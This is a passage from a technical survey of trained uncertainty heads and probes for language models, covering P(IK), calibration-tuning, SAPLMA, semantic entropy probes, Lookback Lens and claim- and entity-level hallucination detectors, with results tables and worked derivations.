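A temperature fitted on one set of questions, though, tends to calibrate a model less well on another. When Tan and colleagues fitted a temperature for Llama 3.1-8B on one of four question sets and applied it to another, ECE was on average 0.089 higher than with a temperature fitted on the second set. They attribute this to differences in accuracy, since a temperature that suits questions the model mostly gets right leaves it overconfident on harder ones. Ranking answers by ordinary outputs requires no labels, but turning the ranks into reliable probabilities usually requires graded answers to questions like the ones users will ask.

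## The case for a dedicated output that scores a whole answer

Temperature scaling uses a set of graded answers to fit a single number, which it applies to every question. The same graded answers can also train an uncertainty head, which learns how the model's internal signals differ between its right and wrong answers.

The argument for a head is that it trains directly on whether answers are correct. Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token, and its loss does not depend on whether the finished answer is true. The model may compute something like familiarity with a topic, but this affects the token probabilities only indirectly, and those probabilities also reflect its choices of wording and length.

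Most of the well-known experiments on such heads date from 2022 to 2024 and used models far weaker than current ones, so their absolute scores are out of date. Researchers still use the designs, though, and the control experiments raise questions that apply to any head.

### What a head can use that a token probability cannot

The simplest head takes the hidden state $h$ at the last token and computes

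$$c = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the weights $w$ and the shift $b$ are the only trainable parts. For a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, that makes 4,097 trainable numbers. Training minimises log loss on graded answers. Because log loss is proper, a flexible enough head with enough data ends up reporting $P(y=1 \mid h)$, the share of right answers among all those that leave the model in state $h$.

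Now take any score $s$ that is a function of $h$. If $H(y \mid \cdot)$ denotes the lowest average log loss that any estimator can reach from a given input, then

$$H(y \mid h) \le H(y \mid s)$$

because an estimator that has $h$ can always compute $s$. The gap between the two sides measures how much information about correctness the score throws away. In the Launcelot Gobbo example, a model may give "Shylock" a probability of 0.5 because it is torn between two characters, or because it is equally likely to open with "He serves". The token probability is the same in both cases. If the hidden states differ, a head can learn to score the second case higher. This would change the order of the answers, which an increasing recalibration map cannot do.

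The inequality describes the best possible estimator, which training may not find. A head with many parameters and few graded answers can overfit, as Guo and colleagues' full-matrix correction did. The sequence probability also depends on the hidden states at every position, so a head that reads only the last hidden state may lack some of the information that determines that probability.

### How P(IK) works

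Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", in the same 2022 study as P(True). P(True) scores an existing answer, while P(IK) predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly, so every answer to the same question gets the same number.

The researchers added a value head, which in reinforcement learning is an extra output that estimates expected reward. Here it is one additional logit, separate from the vocabulary logits. They fine-tuned the entire model along with it. The head produces a value at every token, but the training loss uses only the value at the last token of the question, which also serves as the score after training.

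The model's own answers supply the labels:

1. Take a question from TriviaQA and put ten other questions with answers in front of it, so that the model answers in the expected format.
2. Sample 30 answers at a temperature of 1.
3. Compare each answer with the reference answer by string matching.
4. Add one training example per sample, labelled "I know" if that sample was right and "I don't know" if it was wrong.

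If 20 of the 30 samples are right, the question appears 20 times with the first label and 10 times with the second. With $k$ right answers out of $n$ and a predicted probability $p$, the total log loss for the question is

$$-\bigl[k \ln p + (n-k)\ln(1-p)\bigr]$$

which is lowest at $p = k/n$, here 2/3. The head therefore learns to predict the share of samples that are right, although each label is only a yes or a no. With 30 samples, that share has a standard error of up to 0.09. Kadavath and colleagues found that these noisy labels required unusually large batches, and they used 7,680 examples per training step.

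"Know" is a loose word for what P(IK) measures. If a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks a number at random, it will be right about three quarters of the time. A perfect P(IK) head would therefore output about 0.75, even though the model is only guessing.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampling to Cognition*, object to training a model's confidence on the share of its sampled answers that are correct. That share is zero both for a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times and for one that gives ten different wrong answers, although the first seems much more certain. Their alternative target also uses the spread of the wrong answers, and gives the consistently wrong model a confidence of up to 0.25. They trained Mistral-7B to state its confidence with each target in turn. The new target gave an ECE of 7.8% and an AUROC of 0.727, compared with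 14.8% and 0.702 for the share of correct answers.

The older target still seems correct for a user who wants the probability that an answer is right. If all ten samples are wrong, confidence should be near zero even if they agree. The older target may have done poorly because the reward uses the plain absolute gap between stated and target confidence, which encourages exaggeration. P(IK) avoids this problem by training with log loss.

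### Calibration of P(IK) on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Kadavath and colleagues trained one head for their 52-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA alone and another on TriviaQA, arithmetic, short Python functions and LAMBADA, a test of filling in a missing word in a passage. They trained neither head on GSM8K, the school maths problems.

| Test task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on TriviaQA | Brier, trained on four tasks |
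|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On new TriviaQA questions, the first head was very well calibrated. On other tasks it was often badly calibrated, mostly because it was underconfident. Arithmetic is the clearest case of discrimination transferring without calibration. The head ranked arithmetic problems even better than trivia questions, but its Brier score was worse. Fitting a recalibration map to some graded arithmetic answers could probably have fixed most of the problem. On LAMBADA, the head gave low scores to nearly everything. Its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would get. Its AUROC was only 0.606, so even after recalibration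 its scores would have separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

Training on more tasks improved every number in the table, including those for GSM8K, although the head went from mostly underconfident to overconfident there. The Brier scores penalize some correct estimates, because the head is scored against a yes-or-no label that counts a question as known if more than half of the samples are right. A head that correctly reports 0.6 for a known question gets a penalty of 0.16. Kadavath and colleagues also warn that the GSM8K Brier score mostly reflects problems that the model gets wrong and to which the head gives a low probability.

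Heads trained only on TriviaQA generally had higher AUROC on the unfamiliar tasks in larger models, across sizes from 800 million to 52 billion parameters.

### Source documents and hints

The training examples for P(IK) contained no source documents, so it was not obvious that the head would respond to one. On a test question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was 18%. Putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%.

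TriviaQA comes with relevant Wikipedia articles, so Kadavath and colleagues could repeat the test on many questions. They cut very long articles to 7,000 tokens. Average P(IK) rose when the article was in the prompt, and it rose more for shorter articles, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

They also added hints to GSM8K problems. Showing more of a correct worked solution generally raised P(IK). To produce bad hints, they sampled solutions from the model and kept those that ended in a wrong answer. Bad hints led to lower scores than correct hints did, but the scores were still somewhat too high. A worked solution to a different problem lowered the score. The head trained on four tasks responded more consistently than the one trained on trivia.

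These results show that the head's score depends on what is in the prompt, not just on the question's topic. They are weaker evidence about calibration. The document test measures how far the score rises when the article is present, and a rise from 18% to 78% is appropriate only if the model then answers about 78% of such questions correctly. Every article in the test was also relevant to its question. The results with bad hints suggest that a well-written false passage could also raise P(IK).

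### Calibration-tuning

P(IK) required fine-tuning a whole model. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, tested how much of the model really needs to change. Their method, calibration-tuning, scores a particular answer, and they compared three designs:

- **Probe.** A small neural network reads the last layer's hidden state after the model has processed the question and the proposed answer. The model itself stays frozen.
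- **LoRA.** The same network sits on top, but training also adds corrections of rank 8 to the model's weights, so the hidden states can change to suit the task.
- **LoRA + Prompt.** The separate network goes away. A prompt asks whether the answer is correct, with "i" for no and "ii" for yes, and training adjusts the adapter until the probabilities of those two tokens predict correctness. This is in effect a trained version of P(True).

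The training data were about 20,000 questions from 16 existing datasets, each with an answer from the model and a grade. The researchers kept back 2,000 examples to fit a temperature. They used LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, each in a base and a chat version. They tested on MMLU in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open-ended form, where the model sees no options and writes its own answer.

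On multiple-choice questions, the frozen probe alone beat the untrained baselines. On open-ended questions it was clearly weaker, and good results required both the adapter and the prompt. One baseline measured the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the main one. It was often well calibrated but ranked answers very poorly. Another baseline, asking the model for a percentage, ranked answers about as well as the weaker trained methods but was generally poorly calibrated, even after temperature scaling. Kapoor and colleagues applied temperature scaling before measuring ECE, which made the ECE comparison fairer than most.

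They also tried P(True)-style prompting on stronger models, up to the LLaMA-3 family, but the best AUROC from prompting was still far below that of the weakest calibration-tuned model, LLaMA-2 7B. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of training slightly, because each model judges its own answers, and Kadavath and colleagues had found that smaller models' mistakes are easier to spot.

#### The penalty that keeps the adapter calibrated

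An adapter can do harm if it pulls the model too far from its original state. Kapoor and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss:

$$-\bigl[y\ln c + (1-y)\ln(1-c)\bigr] + \kappa \,\text{JSD}(p_0 \,\|\, p)$$

Here $p_0$ and $p$ are the next-token probabilities of the original and the tuned model on the answer text, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint $m$:

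$$\text{JSD}(p_0 \,\|\, p) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, m)$$

Averaged over the six models, the penalty reduced ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised AUROC only from 0.702 to 0.716, so it mainly improved calibration. The regularised method distinguishes right answers from wrong ones moderately well but far from reliably, since an AUROC of 0.716 means that it scores the wrong answer above the right one in more than a quarter of random pairs.

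#### How many graded answers it takes

Around 1,000 graded examples were enough to beat the simpler baselines on open-ended questions, and they worked almost as well as 20,000. The gains from adding more data shrank after about 5,000 examples. The smallest set tested had 200.

Grading can be automated, but the grader's mistakes then become part of the training data. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the open-ended answers. In a check on five subjects, its estimate of the model's accuracy differed from the human estimate by 8.7 percentage points on average, and by 14.8 in both anatomy and maths. The average difference was 16.8 points for string matching and 4.5 for GPT-4. A head trained on such grades learns to predict which answers the grader will mark correct, and testing it with the same grader will not reveal the grader's mistakes.

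#### Transfer to other subjects, formats and tasks

The training set contained almost no social science questions, yet LoRA + Prompt did about as well on social science as on other subjects. It also transferred between multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Transfer from multiple choice to open-ended was harder, and the frozen probe failed at it, but LoRA + Prompt trained on multiple choice still beat a probe trained on open-ended questions. On questions with no known answer, LoRA + Prompt gave lower confidence than the untrained prompt did.

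Code was a harder test because the training data contained no code. Three models each wrote solutions to 62 easy programming problems, and the temperature came from the original mix of datasets.

| Model | Problems solved | ECE, prompting only | ECE, LoRA + Prompt | AUROC, prompting only | AUROC, LoRA + Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 of 62 | 41.0% | 46.4% | 0.569 | 0.800 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 of 62 | 70.2% | 21.4% | 0.662 | 0.851 |
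| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 of 62 | 52.7% | 56.1% | 0.471 | 0.702 |

AUROC improved for all three models, while ECE improved for one and got slightly worse for the other two. The sample is tiny, and LLaMA-2's AUROC is based on just two correct solutions. Its ECE is still informative, because the model solved 3% of the problems and the head must have given its solutions an average confidence above 40% to produce an error that large. As with P(IK), the ranking transferred to the new task much better than the probabilities did.

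#### Effects on users, and a later attempt

Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether people use the scores. They recruited 181 participants to answer MMLU questions with help from Mistral 7B Instruct. Groups of about 20 saw different kinds of confidence score. Participants relied on the model more when a calibration-tuned score was high, and they mostly ignored random scores. The scores helped the weakest participants more than they raised average accuracy, and Kapoor and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

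The method may not carry over well to newer models. *Do Language Models know what they know?*, a post on the Nous Research forum, describes a run on phi4-instruct with about 20,000 examples, in which preliminary results were not substantially better than the baselines. This informal report on one model deserves little weight, but the concern is plausible, because a head has less room to improve on newer models' scores if those scores are already better without training.

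### Smaller heads and other add-ons

SAPLMA, short for Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations, is an early frozen-feature head that Azaria and Mitchell proposed in 2023. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes it as a network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units that reads one hidden state of a model and outputs the probability that a statement is true. With an input of 4,096 numbers, it has about 1.1 million trainable parameters. Azaria and Mitchell worked with OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, which each have 32 layers, and tried hidden states from five layers, ranging from the 16th to the last. They trained on statements about five topics and tested on a sixth, so the network could not succeed by memorising a topic. On test sets in which half the statements were true, it labelled 71% to 83% of statements correctly, depending on the model.

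SAPLMA is still in use. *LUMOS* (2026) applies it to multiple-choice questions by scoring each option and picking the one with the highest score. It selects the layer with the best AUROC on held-out data. Picking an option this way depends only on how the options rank, so it doesn't test calibration.

Graded statements are expensive in specialist fields, and Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, found a way to train a head without them. For each question, they store a hidden state from the model's most likely answer, then sample ten more answers and compute semantic entropy. They pick a threshold $\gamma$ that splits the entropies $H_j$ into a low and a high group with as little spread inside each as possible:

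$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_\gamma \sum_{H_j < \gamma}(H_j - \bar{H}_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{H_j \ge \gamma}(H_j - \bar{H}_{\text{high}})^2$$

A logistic regression then learns to predict the group from the hidden state. Sampling happens only during training. Afterwards, the head uses a single hidden state, which can even come from the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

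On questions from new datasets, these probes detected wrong answers better than probes trained on correctness did, but not as well as methods that sample answers every time, which need about ten times as much computation. Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is easier to read from a hidden state because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on outside facts and noisy grades. *SEReDeEP* (2025), which builds such probes into a detector for retrieval-based answers, reports that replacing the sampling with probes lowers precision by about 10%.

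The probe outputs the probability that semantic entropy is high, not the probability that the answer is wrong. Like semantic entropy itself, it misses errors that the model repeats in every sample. Turning its output into a confidence estimate requires a recalibration map fitted on graded answers, though far fewer than are needed to train a head on correctness from scratch.

LitCab, which Liu, Khalifa and Wang introduced in 2023, corrects the token probabilities instead of producing a separate score. A single linear layer reads the hidden state $h$ and adds a shift to the logits $z$:

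$$z' = z + Wh + b$$

Training on right and wrong answers adjusts the shift so that right answers become more probable. The shift depends on the context, so LitCab can reorder answers. The matrix needs one row per vocabulary entry, so for Llama 2-7B, which has 32,000 entries, it contains about 131 million parameters, just under 2% of the model's total. Over eight text generation tasks, Liu, Khalifa and Wang reduced this model's average expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 30%.

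An epinet addresses a different problem. Osband, Wen and colleagues designed it in *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) to separate ignorance, which more evidence could remove, from noise, which it could not. The epinet is a small network that reads the main model's features $\phi(x)$ together with a random input $u$, and adds its output to that of the main model:

$$f(x,u) = \mu(x) + e(\phi(x),u)$$

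When the model is run with many values of $u$, its outputs agree where the training data settle the answer and vary elsewhere. Suppose two yes/no questions both get an average probability of 0.5. On the first, every $u$ gives 0.5. On the second, half of them give 0.9 and half give 0.1. The entropy of the average is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ for both. For the first question, the average entropy of the individual outputs is also 0.693, so all of the uncertainty is noise. For the second, that average is 0.325, so 0.325 of the uncertainty is noise and the remaining 0.368 is ignorance.

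Both questions still get a confidence of 0.5, so an epinet does not necessarily improve a confidence estimate. The split is more useful for deciding what to do next, since looking something up can help with the second question but not with the first. In tests by Osband and colleagues, which did not involve answers from language models, networks with an epinet performed better than ensembles of a hundred or more networks while using a small fraction of the computation.

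### Whether a head learns about the model or the question

A head could do well without learning anything about what the model knows. It might simply recognise hard questions. Suppose half of all questions are easy, with 90% of answers right, and half are hard, with 30% right. A head that gives 0.9 to every easy question and 0.3 to every hard one is perfectly calibrated. Of the right answers, 75% belong to easy questions, compared with 12.5% of the wrong ones. The AUROC is therefore

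$$0.75 \times 0.875 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.75 \times 0.125 + 0.25 \times 0.875) \approx 0.81$$

even though the head ignores the answers completely. The AUROC of 0.864 that P(IK) reached on TriviaQA could come largely from recognising hard questions.

A difficulty score is still a legitimate confidence estimate for a user who asks familiar kinds of questions and gets one answer to each. It can't help choose between two answers to the same question, because both get the same score. It can also be inaccurate when the topics change.

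Kadavath and colleagues tested the objection with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different training data. They gave each a P(IK) head and looked at the TriviaQA questions that only one model answered correctly, 650 for A and 826 for B.

| | Questions only A gets right | Questions only B gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) of A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Average P(IK) of B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

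Each head gave higher scores to the questions its own model could answer. If both had learned the same general notion of difficulty, both would have scored the same set of questions higher. The differences are only about six percentage points, however, so most of what determines the scores seems to be common to both models.

The same study trained heads for both models on each model's labels. A head starting from B predicted B's successes better than one starting from A, with an AUROC of 0.872 compared with 0.846. For A's successes, the AUROC was 0.863 with either starting model. On average, starting from the model whose answers the head was predicting raised AUROC by about 0.013.

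Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether a head that is given an answer uses it. They kept the grades in the training set but replaced the model's answers with wrong options, so only the question could help predict the grade. A head trained this way performed about as well as the frozen probe, but much worse than LoRA + Prompt trained on the real answers. LoRA + Prompt therefore does use the answer. The frozen probe may use little beyond the question, although two heads can reach the same score in different ways.

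Another of their controls gives stronger evidence against the idea that heads read private knowledge. They trained classifiers on general-purpose sentence embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers without access to the model that wrote the answer. On open-ended MMLU, these classifiers did about as well as the frozen probe. Mistral 7B was also better than LLaMA-2 7B at predicting whether LLaMA-2 7B's answers were right. This does not contradict the small advantage of 0.013 that Kadavath and colleagues found for a model's own head, because their two models were about equally capable, and a stronger judge can easily outweigh an effect of that size.

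This evidence is incomplete because Kapoor and colleagues' probe reads only the last layer, which the model uses to predict the next token. Earlier layers may contain more information about correctness, and both SAPLMA and the semantic entropy probes were tested on different layers to find the best one. The comparison with sentence embeddings does not rule out a better result from a middle layer.

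Overall, the experiments give stronger support for training on correctness than for the claim that only a model's own internals contain the relevant signal. In practice, the operator of a closed commercial model can collect a thousand of its answers, have them graded, and train an open model to predict which are right.

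## Dedicated heads that score single claims and reasoning steps

P(IK) and calibration-tuning give one number to a whole answer. That suits a trivia question but not a page of text. When Mistral 7B writes short biographies of famous people, each one contains about 22 separate claims, and about 73% of the claims are right. If the errors were independent, the chance that a whole biography is right would be

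$$0.73^{22} \approx 0.001$$

Real errors probably cluster in the biographies of people the model knows least about, so the true figure is higher. Still, a well-calibrated probability that the whole text is correct would be low for most biographies. A score of 0.73 for the share of correct claims is more informative, but it doesn't show which six of the 22 claims to check.

Pipelines such as SAFE and FActScore check a text by splitting it into claims, searching for evidence on each and using a language model to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that a single sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches and model calls. A head that uses internal signals the model has already computed requires far less computation.

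### Lookback Lens and Factoscope

In much of this work, a hallucination is a false or fabricated statement. *Lookback Lens* (2024), by Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, targets contextual hallucinations, or faithfulness errors, which are statements that the text in the prompt does not support. It assumes that a model summarising a document should place a lot of attention on the document, so heavy attention to the model's own earlier output is a warning sign.

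Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which are parallel sets of attention weights and have nothing to do with uncertainty heads. For attention head $q$ in layer $l$, let $A_{\text{context}}$ be the average weight on each token of the prompt and $A_{\text{gen}}$ the average weight on each token written so far. The lookback ratio is

$$\text{LR}^{q,l} = \frac{A_{\text{context}}^{q,l}}{A_{\text{context}}^{q,l} + A_{\text{gen}}^{q,l}}$$

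Suppose an attention head puts 40% of its weight on a prompt of 100 tokens and 60% on 50 tokens of output. The average weights per token are 0.004 and 0.012, and the ratio of the prompt average to the sum of the two is 0.25. *LEMON* (2026), a later paper on monitoring models through their attention, specifies that the weights come from the position just before the token in question, because the model computes that token's probabilities there.

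A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,024 such ratios per token, and a logistic regression turns them into a hallucination score. Training the regression takes roughly 1,000 to 2,000 labelled examples. Chuang and colleagues also use this classifier while the model writes. They sample eight candidate continuations and keep the one with the best score, which can't help when all eight are wrong.

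Factoscope (He et al., 2024) tracks how an answer forms across a model's layers. A model normally converts only the final layer's hidden state into logits. Factoscope applies the same conversion at every layer to get a provisional guess from each. Its features include the logits of the top candidate tokens, how similar the top candidates of neighbouring layers are, and how highly each layer ranks the token that the model eventually writes.

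### How the claim-level head works

Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, kept the focus on attention but dropped the averaging, which they think throws away useful information. Their head scores one claim at a time:

1. For every token, collect its attention weights to the $k$ tokens just before it, from every attention head in every layer. Add the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates for that token.
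2. Pass these numbers through a small network that compresses them into a shorter list.
3. Add one of two learned vectors to each token's list, depending on whether the token belongs to the claim under review. This claim-membership embedding lets the same text be scored again for a different claim.
4. Run a small transformer encoder over the text, so that each token's representation can take account of the others.
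5. Average the results over the claim's tokens, and let a two-layer classifier output a probability $u$ that the claim is a hallucination. The confidence estimate is $1-u$.

For a model with 32 layers, 32 attention heads per layer and $k = 2$, the attention features alone come to

$$32 \times 32 \times 2 = 2{,}048$$

numbers per token. The head has around 10 million parameters. It trains with binary cross-entropy, the log loss on right-or-wrong labels, while the language model stays frozen, so the text it writes is exactly the same with or without the head.

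The best $k$ was small, between 2 and 5 in most tests, and the final heads for both main models use 2. This is surprising given where the idea came from, because a window of two tokens rarely reaches back to the prompt, so the head cannot be relying on how much the model attends to its instructions. Shelmanov and colleagues suggest that attention weights reflect how each generation step depends on earlier ones, and that the encoder can combine short windows into longer patterns. In their analysis, most attention heads showed almost no correlation with hallucination, while a few showed a moderate one, strongest for attention to the previous token. They don't explain why those few attention heads correlate with hallucination.

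### Labels from GPT-4o

A claim-level head needs claim-level labels, which would be very expensive to collect by hand, so Shelmanov and colleagues automated the labelling. They prompted each language model to write texts such as biographies of fairly famous people, expecting it to have enough information to attempt them but still make mistakes. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, then split each text into atomic claims and labelled each one as supported, unsupported or unknown. It reasoned about each claim at length before giving a one-word verdict, which worked much better than giving the verdict directly.

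For Mistral 7B, 3,300 prompts gave 57,671 claims. Labelling them cost around $100, or less than 0.2 cents per claim. The model generated the texts, and no errors were added, because a head trained on artificial mistakes might learn to recognise that they were artificial.

The price is so low partly because the pipeline has no search step. GPT-4o labels claims using only what it learned in training, so if it has learned the same error as Mistral, it labels the false claim "supported". As with the automatic grades in calibration-tuning, the tests can't reveal such mistakes, because the same pipeline labelled the test sets. A head could even score worse for correctly flagging a false claim as doubtful if GPT-4o had labelled that claim "supported".

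### Results on eight topics and four languages

The test sets contain 100 prompts on each of eight topics. Only biographies appeared in the training data. The language model is Mistral 7B, and the metric is PR-AUC for detecting unsupported claims. Claim conditioned probability (CCP) is the strongest method that needs no training. It uses a small entailment model to adjust token probabilities, so that two wordings of the same fact don't count as doubt about the fact. SAPLMA reads hidden states, as before.

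| Topic | Chance | CCP | SAPLMA | Factoscope | Lookback Lens | Shelmanov head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
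| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The head scores highest on every topic except landmarks, where SAPLMA beats it by 0.01. On books, landmarks and events, CCP is not far above chance, while the head scores about three times chance or more. Mistral makes far fewer mistakes about movies than in biographies, which lowers the chance level from 0.29 to 0.10. This may explain much of the head's drop from 0.66 on biographies to 0.47 on movies, which could otherwise suggest poor transfer.

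Training on more topics barely improved performance. When Shelmanov and colleagues added data from every topic except the one being tested, PR-AUC rose by 0.02 on events, 0.01 on movies and artworks, and not at all on the other four. They took this as a sign that larger and more varied training sets would help, but the gains are too small to be strong evidence for or against that, particularly since the extra data came from just 700 texts.

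For the language test, they trained a head for Gemma 2 9B on English biographies and applied it to biographies in three other languages. The head's PR-AUC was 0.58 in Russian, 0.54 in Chinese and 0.44 in German, compared with 0.49, 0.44 and 0.31 for CCP. Chance levels were 0.34, 0.23 and 0.15. Lookback Lens, also trained on English, matched the head in Russian and scored 0.05 or 0.06 lower in the other two languages. The test did not cover a change in both language and topic, such as applying the head to Chinese questions about inventions.

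#### Which features matter

Shelmanov and colleagues trained the same transformer head on different inputs to separate the effect of the features from that of the design. They compared PR-AUC, given here in percent, on held-out biographies.

| Input to the head | PR-AUC |
|---|---|
| Hidden states only | 58.2 |
| Factoscope features | 58.8 |
| Attention, token probabilities and hidden states | 58.9 |
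| Lookback ratios | 60.9 |
| Attention and token probabilities | 64.2 |

Adding hidden states to the best input lowered the score from 64.2 by more than five points. A head could have kept that score by ignoring the hidden states, so they can only have hurt by making training harder. Heads with hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the data, while attention-based heads could train for more than ten passes without overfitting. Shelmanov and colleagues think hidden states encode too much about the particular topic.

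The comparison also shows that Lookback Lens performed worse largely because of its simple classifier. With the same transformer, its ratios score within 3.3 points of the raw attention weights, while the original logistic regression scored 10 points below the full head on the biographies test set. Factoscope already uses the transformer head in the topic table, so its lower score there has more to do with its features.

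#### Running cost

The head adds 4.9% to generation time and takes 40 MB of memory, while CCP adds 8.6% and needs about 1.5 GB for its entailment model. These timings, from 800 texts with 18,852 claims, exclude splitting the text into claims, which GPT-4o did in the experiments. Shelmanov and colleagues argue that a small specialised model could do this while adding negligible time, which seems plausible, but a system that calls a large model to extract claims will add considerably more than 5%. They have also released heads that score individual tokens and need no claim extraction.

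### Why the scores may not be calibrated

Because PR-AUC measures only ranking, the results above say little about whether claims with $u = 0.3$ are wrong 30% of the time.

There is also a specific reason to distrust the raw values. Wrong claims are in the minority, and the training compensates by giving each of them a larger weight $w$ in the loss. For a claim with a true error probability $p$, the expected loss becomes

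$$-w\,p\ln u - (1-p)\ln(1-u)$$

which is lowest at

$$u = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

If errors are given a weight of $w = 4$ and the true probability of error is $p = 0.2$, the head minimises its expected loss by outputting 0.5. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, but the weighted version rewards overstating the risk of error. Shelmanov and colleagues tuned the weight to maximise PR-AUC, which doesn't penalise this distortion.

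If the weight $w$ is known, dividing the odds $u/(1-u)$ by $w$ corrects the estimate. A map fitted on biographies could still fail on other topics. The share of wrong claims is about two thirds lower in texts about movies than in biographies, so a head trained on biographies may overestimate the risk in texts about movies.

### Marking false names and dates as they appear

Claims can be extracted only after the model has finished at least a sentence. To flag errors while the model is still writing, Obeso and colleagues trained probes on entities, such as names, dates and citations, which correspond to specific tokens. Their basic head is a linear probe, like the simplest whole-answer head, but it gives every token a probability of belonging to a hallucinated entity. It reads hidden states from about 95% of the way up the model. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens.

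An error may affect only part of an entity, such as the last two digits of the year in "born in 2002". The loss therefore mixes two terms, one that compares every token with its label and one that compares only the highest-scoring token of each entity. Training starts with the first term, which gives steadier feedback, and gradually shifts to the second. A stronger version adds LoRA adapters to the layers below the probe.

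Claude 4 Sonnet used web search to label entities in long answers to questions about science, famous people, court cases and academic references. An entity counted as hallucinated if the search found too little evidence for it. The table gives AUROC for two Llama models. LongFact and HealthBench require long answers, and neither HealthBench nor the MATH problems appeared in training. The untrained column shows the best of perplexity, token entropy and semantic entropy on each test.

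| Test | Model | Best untrained score | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (medical) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench (medical) | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
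| MATH | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| MATH | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

Training a probe is much easier to justify for long text than for short answers. For the 8B model, plain token entropy beats the linear probe on TriviaQA, and semantic entropy narrowly beats it on MATH. On long medical answers, the linear probe leads by almost 0.2. Short answers are also a poor substitute for long text as training data, which is an obstacle because trivia answers are much easier to grade. Probes trained on trivia stayed about 0.10 behind on long text however many examples they had, whereas probes trained on long text lost less than 0.05 on trivia.

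A probe with an AUROC of 0.905 still makes many errors. At a threshold that falsely flags 10% of correct entities, the LoRA probe for the 70B model catches 72% of the hallucinated ones on LongFact. If 100 entities in 1,000 were false, it would flag 72 of those along with 90 correct ones, so most of its flags would be wrong. Obeso and colleagues also tried having the 70B model stop and say it didn't know whenever a probe score crossed a threshold. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, this made its remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. They consider the method not yet ready for production use.

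LoRA adapters also alter what the model writes, so Obeso and colleagues added a penalty similar to the one in calibration-tuning. With a moderate penalty, the 8B model's AUROC on LongFact was 0.890, compared with 0.894 without it, and the model's output barely changed. The linear probe needs no such penalty because it doesn't affect the model's output.

#### How noisy the labels are

Unlike GPT-4o in the claim pipeline, this labeller could check sources. In a test by Obeso and colleagues, a human annotator agreed with it on 84% of 50 entities. Obeso and colleagues also inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labeller found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

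Those rates would seriously distort calibration. Suppose 100 of 1,000 entities are false. The labeller would mark about 81 of the false ones and 142 of the 900 true ones as hallucinated, 223 in total. A head perfectly calibrated to these labels would report an average error probability of 22% when the real rate is 10%, and nearly two thirds of its "hallucinated" training examples would be correct. Planted errors may not be typical of real ones, so these figures are only rough. But recalibrating the head on more labels from the same source would preserve the bias.

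Entity labels can also miss errors in the relation between entities. "Marie Curie was born in Paris" contains a real person and a real city, but the relation between them is wrong. The labeller sometimes marks a whole phrase instead, which catches some of these errors but makes it less clear what counts as an entity.

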